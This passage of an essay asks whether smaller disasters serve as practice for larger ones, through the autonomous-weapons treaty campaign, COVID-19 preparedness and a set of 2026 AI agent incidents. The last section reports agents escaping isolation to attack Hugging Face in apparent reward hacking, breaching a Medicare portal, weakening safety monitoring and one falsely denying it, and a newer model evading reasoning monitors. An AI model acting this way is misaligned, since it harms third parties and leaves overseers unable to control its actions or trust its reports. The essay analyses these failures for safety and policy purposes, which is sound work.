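### Agreeing on an action for different reasons

Autonomous weapons are also a test of whether the AI safety and AI ethics camps can work together. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that present and future concerns are connected in practice. The rules and institutions that governments create for today's AI will affect what they can do about later systems, and research that makes AI more robust or easier to understand helps with both sets of concerns. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to study these connections instead of treating the concerns as rivals.

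In 2021, Stix and Maas proposed that the camps agree on particular policies without agreeing on the reasons. They called this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They considered applying it to protecting public debate and informed decisions from the effects of AI. Someone who cares about present harms might support this because false stories hurt minorities, while someone who fears extinction might want voters and officials to be able to think clearly in a crisis.

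The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons is a fairly good example of people agreeing on a policy for different reasons, although nobody set it up to test that idea. The Red Cross wants to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Human Rights Watch warns that nobody may be accountable when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. Aguirre shares some of these moral objections, but he also wants the treaty to set a precedent for AGI and fears weapons of mass destruction. All three support binding international rules, and they didn't need to settle their disagreements first.

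The campaigners persuaded many governments, but states that had never joined their agreement blocked the treaty, so the campaigners' cooperation doesn't seem to have been the problem. If the AI safety and AI ethics communities cooperated on other policies, they might also find that their differences had not been the main obstacle, because companies and governments with something to lose would still oppose them.

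A coalition like this could split over details. Suppose the experts produce a weak text in 2028 that bans a few cheap weapons for killing people and implicitly accepts the rest. Those who mainly want rival powers to practise agreeing might welcome it because the powers had at last agreed on something, while those who want to protect people from these weapons might think it worse than nothing, since it could make the weapons it doesn't ban look legitimate. The groups would then have to discuss the reasons they had been able to leave aside.

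### COVID-19

COVID-19 gave people who worry about engineered pandemics a chance to practise on a real pandemic that was terrible but could not end humanity. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic in the next hundred years at 1 in 30, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a natural one.

Some preparation had begun before the virus appeared. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran Event 201, an exercise in which officials and executives responded to a fictional coronavirus that killed 65 million people. Open Philanthropy helped fund it. Its designers had chosen the right kind of virus, though the exercise was not a forecast.

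The same centre and two partners also published the Global Health Security Index that month. It ranked the United States as the best prepared of 195 countries and the United Kingdom second, but both then had some of the highest death rates among rich countries. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) later corrected for age and for deaths that governments had not reported, and found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. The index was therefore informative, but a government that relied on its ranking would have been far too confident.

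The UK COVID-19 Inquiry's first report (2024) concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its plans were mainly for influenza, and they focused on coping with the spread of a disease instead of preventing it. Officials had practised for a problem that had too little in common with COVID-19.

South Korea had practised on a disease more like COVID-19. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, infected 186 people there and killed 38. The government had been slow to test people, and it later changed the law to let laboratories use new tests quickly in an emergency. It approved its first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, when the country had fewer than 20 confirmed cases.

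Research on MERS also helped scientists develop COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers had found a way to hold a protein on the surface of the MERS virus in the shape that best prepares the immune system. Moderna and Pfizer's partner BioNTech used the same technique against COVID-19, and Oxford University adapted a vaccine design it had already tried against MERS. American regulators authorized the first vaccine eleven months after Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence. This is probably the strongest case in recent history of work on one problem serving as practice for a later one. It is less clear how much this work would help against an engineered pathogen, which might not resemble any virus researchers had studied.

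Some lessons came too late to help in the same pandemic. In 2020 a new group called 1Day Sooner, with support from effective altruists, recruited volunteers for trials in which researchers deliberately infect people to test vaccines faster. British researchers began the first such study of COVID-19 in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. The delay suggested that researchers and regulators should settle the ethics and procedures for these trials before the next pandemic.

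Pandemic preparedness has not lasted well. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests and other defences, but Congress provided nothing close to that. Guarding Against Pandemics, a group that effective altruists had set up to lobby for such funding, depended heavily on the founder of FTX and lost his support when the exchange collapsed in 2022. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer had made. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but they left its rules on sharing virus samples and vaccines for later, and the United States had already announced that it would leave the organization.

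Chugg's argument for error correction depends on people remembering corrections as well as discovering them. South Korea put what it learned from a small outbreak into law within about a year. The United States went through a far larger disaster, but within five years it was cancelling work on one of the methods that had succeeded.

### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents' cybersecurity skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

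This looks like reward hacking. People in AI safety had been warning about this kind of failure for a decade, but OpenAI didn't prevent it.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It was close to the kind of case the practice argument requires, since the failure was visible, outsiders could study it, and people could still correct it. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. They reported in October that an agent could have avoided the monitoring in several ways, and that nobody was monitoring the agents during reinforcement learning when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors all such training, and all evaluations, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

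In September OpenAI also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI had promised to let bad behaviour block a launch after GPT-4o's flattery in 2025. This is a clear example of a company applying a lesson from an earlier model to a stronger one, although the July break-in may also have influenced the decision.

The feedback took much longer to reach people outside the company. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to the magazine *Information Age*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and his government began to plan tighter rules for AI. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving,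 most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*. For several months, other developers and regulators could not have learned from most of these mistakes. People who make the practice argument usually assume that those who need to see a failure can see it, but here OpenAI had reasons to keep quiet and decided when others would find out.

Courts and regulators may change that. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The US Federal Trade Commission had already demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly including some about safety incidents. A decade of published warnings about reward hacking may make it harder for a company to claim that such an attack was unforeseeable. But companies that expect their admissions to end up in court may publish fewer of them unless the law requires it.

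It is too early to say whether the fixes will last. On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of recognizing tests and, in some tests, was better at evading systems that monitor an AI's reasoning. Better monitoring had been one of the main responses to the summer's incidents, so a model that evades it better could undo some of the progress.

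About three months passed between the break-in and the October report on OpenAI's monitoring. If each round of failure, investigation and repair takes that long, developers have time for about four more before the end of 2027, each with more capable agents than the last.
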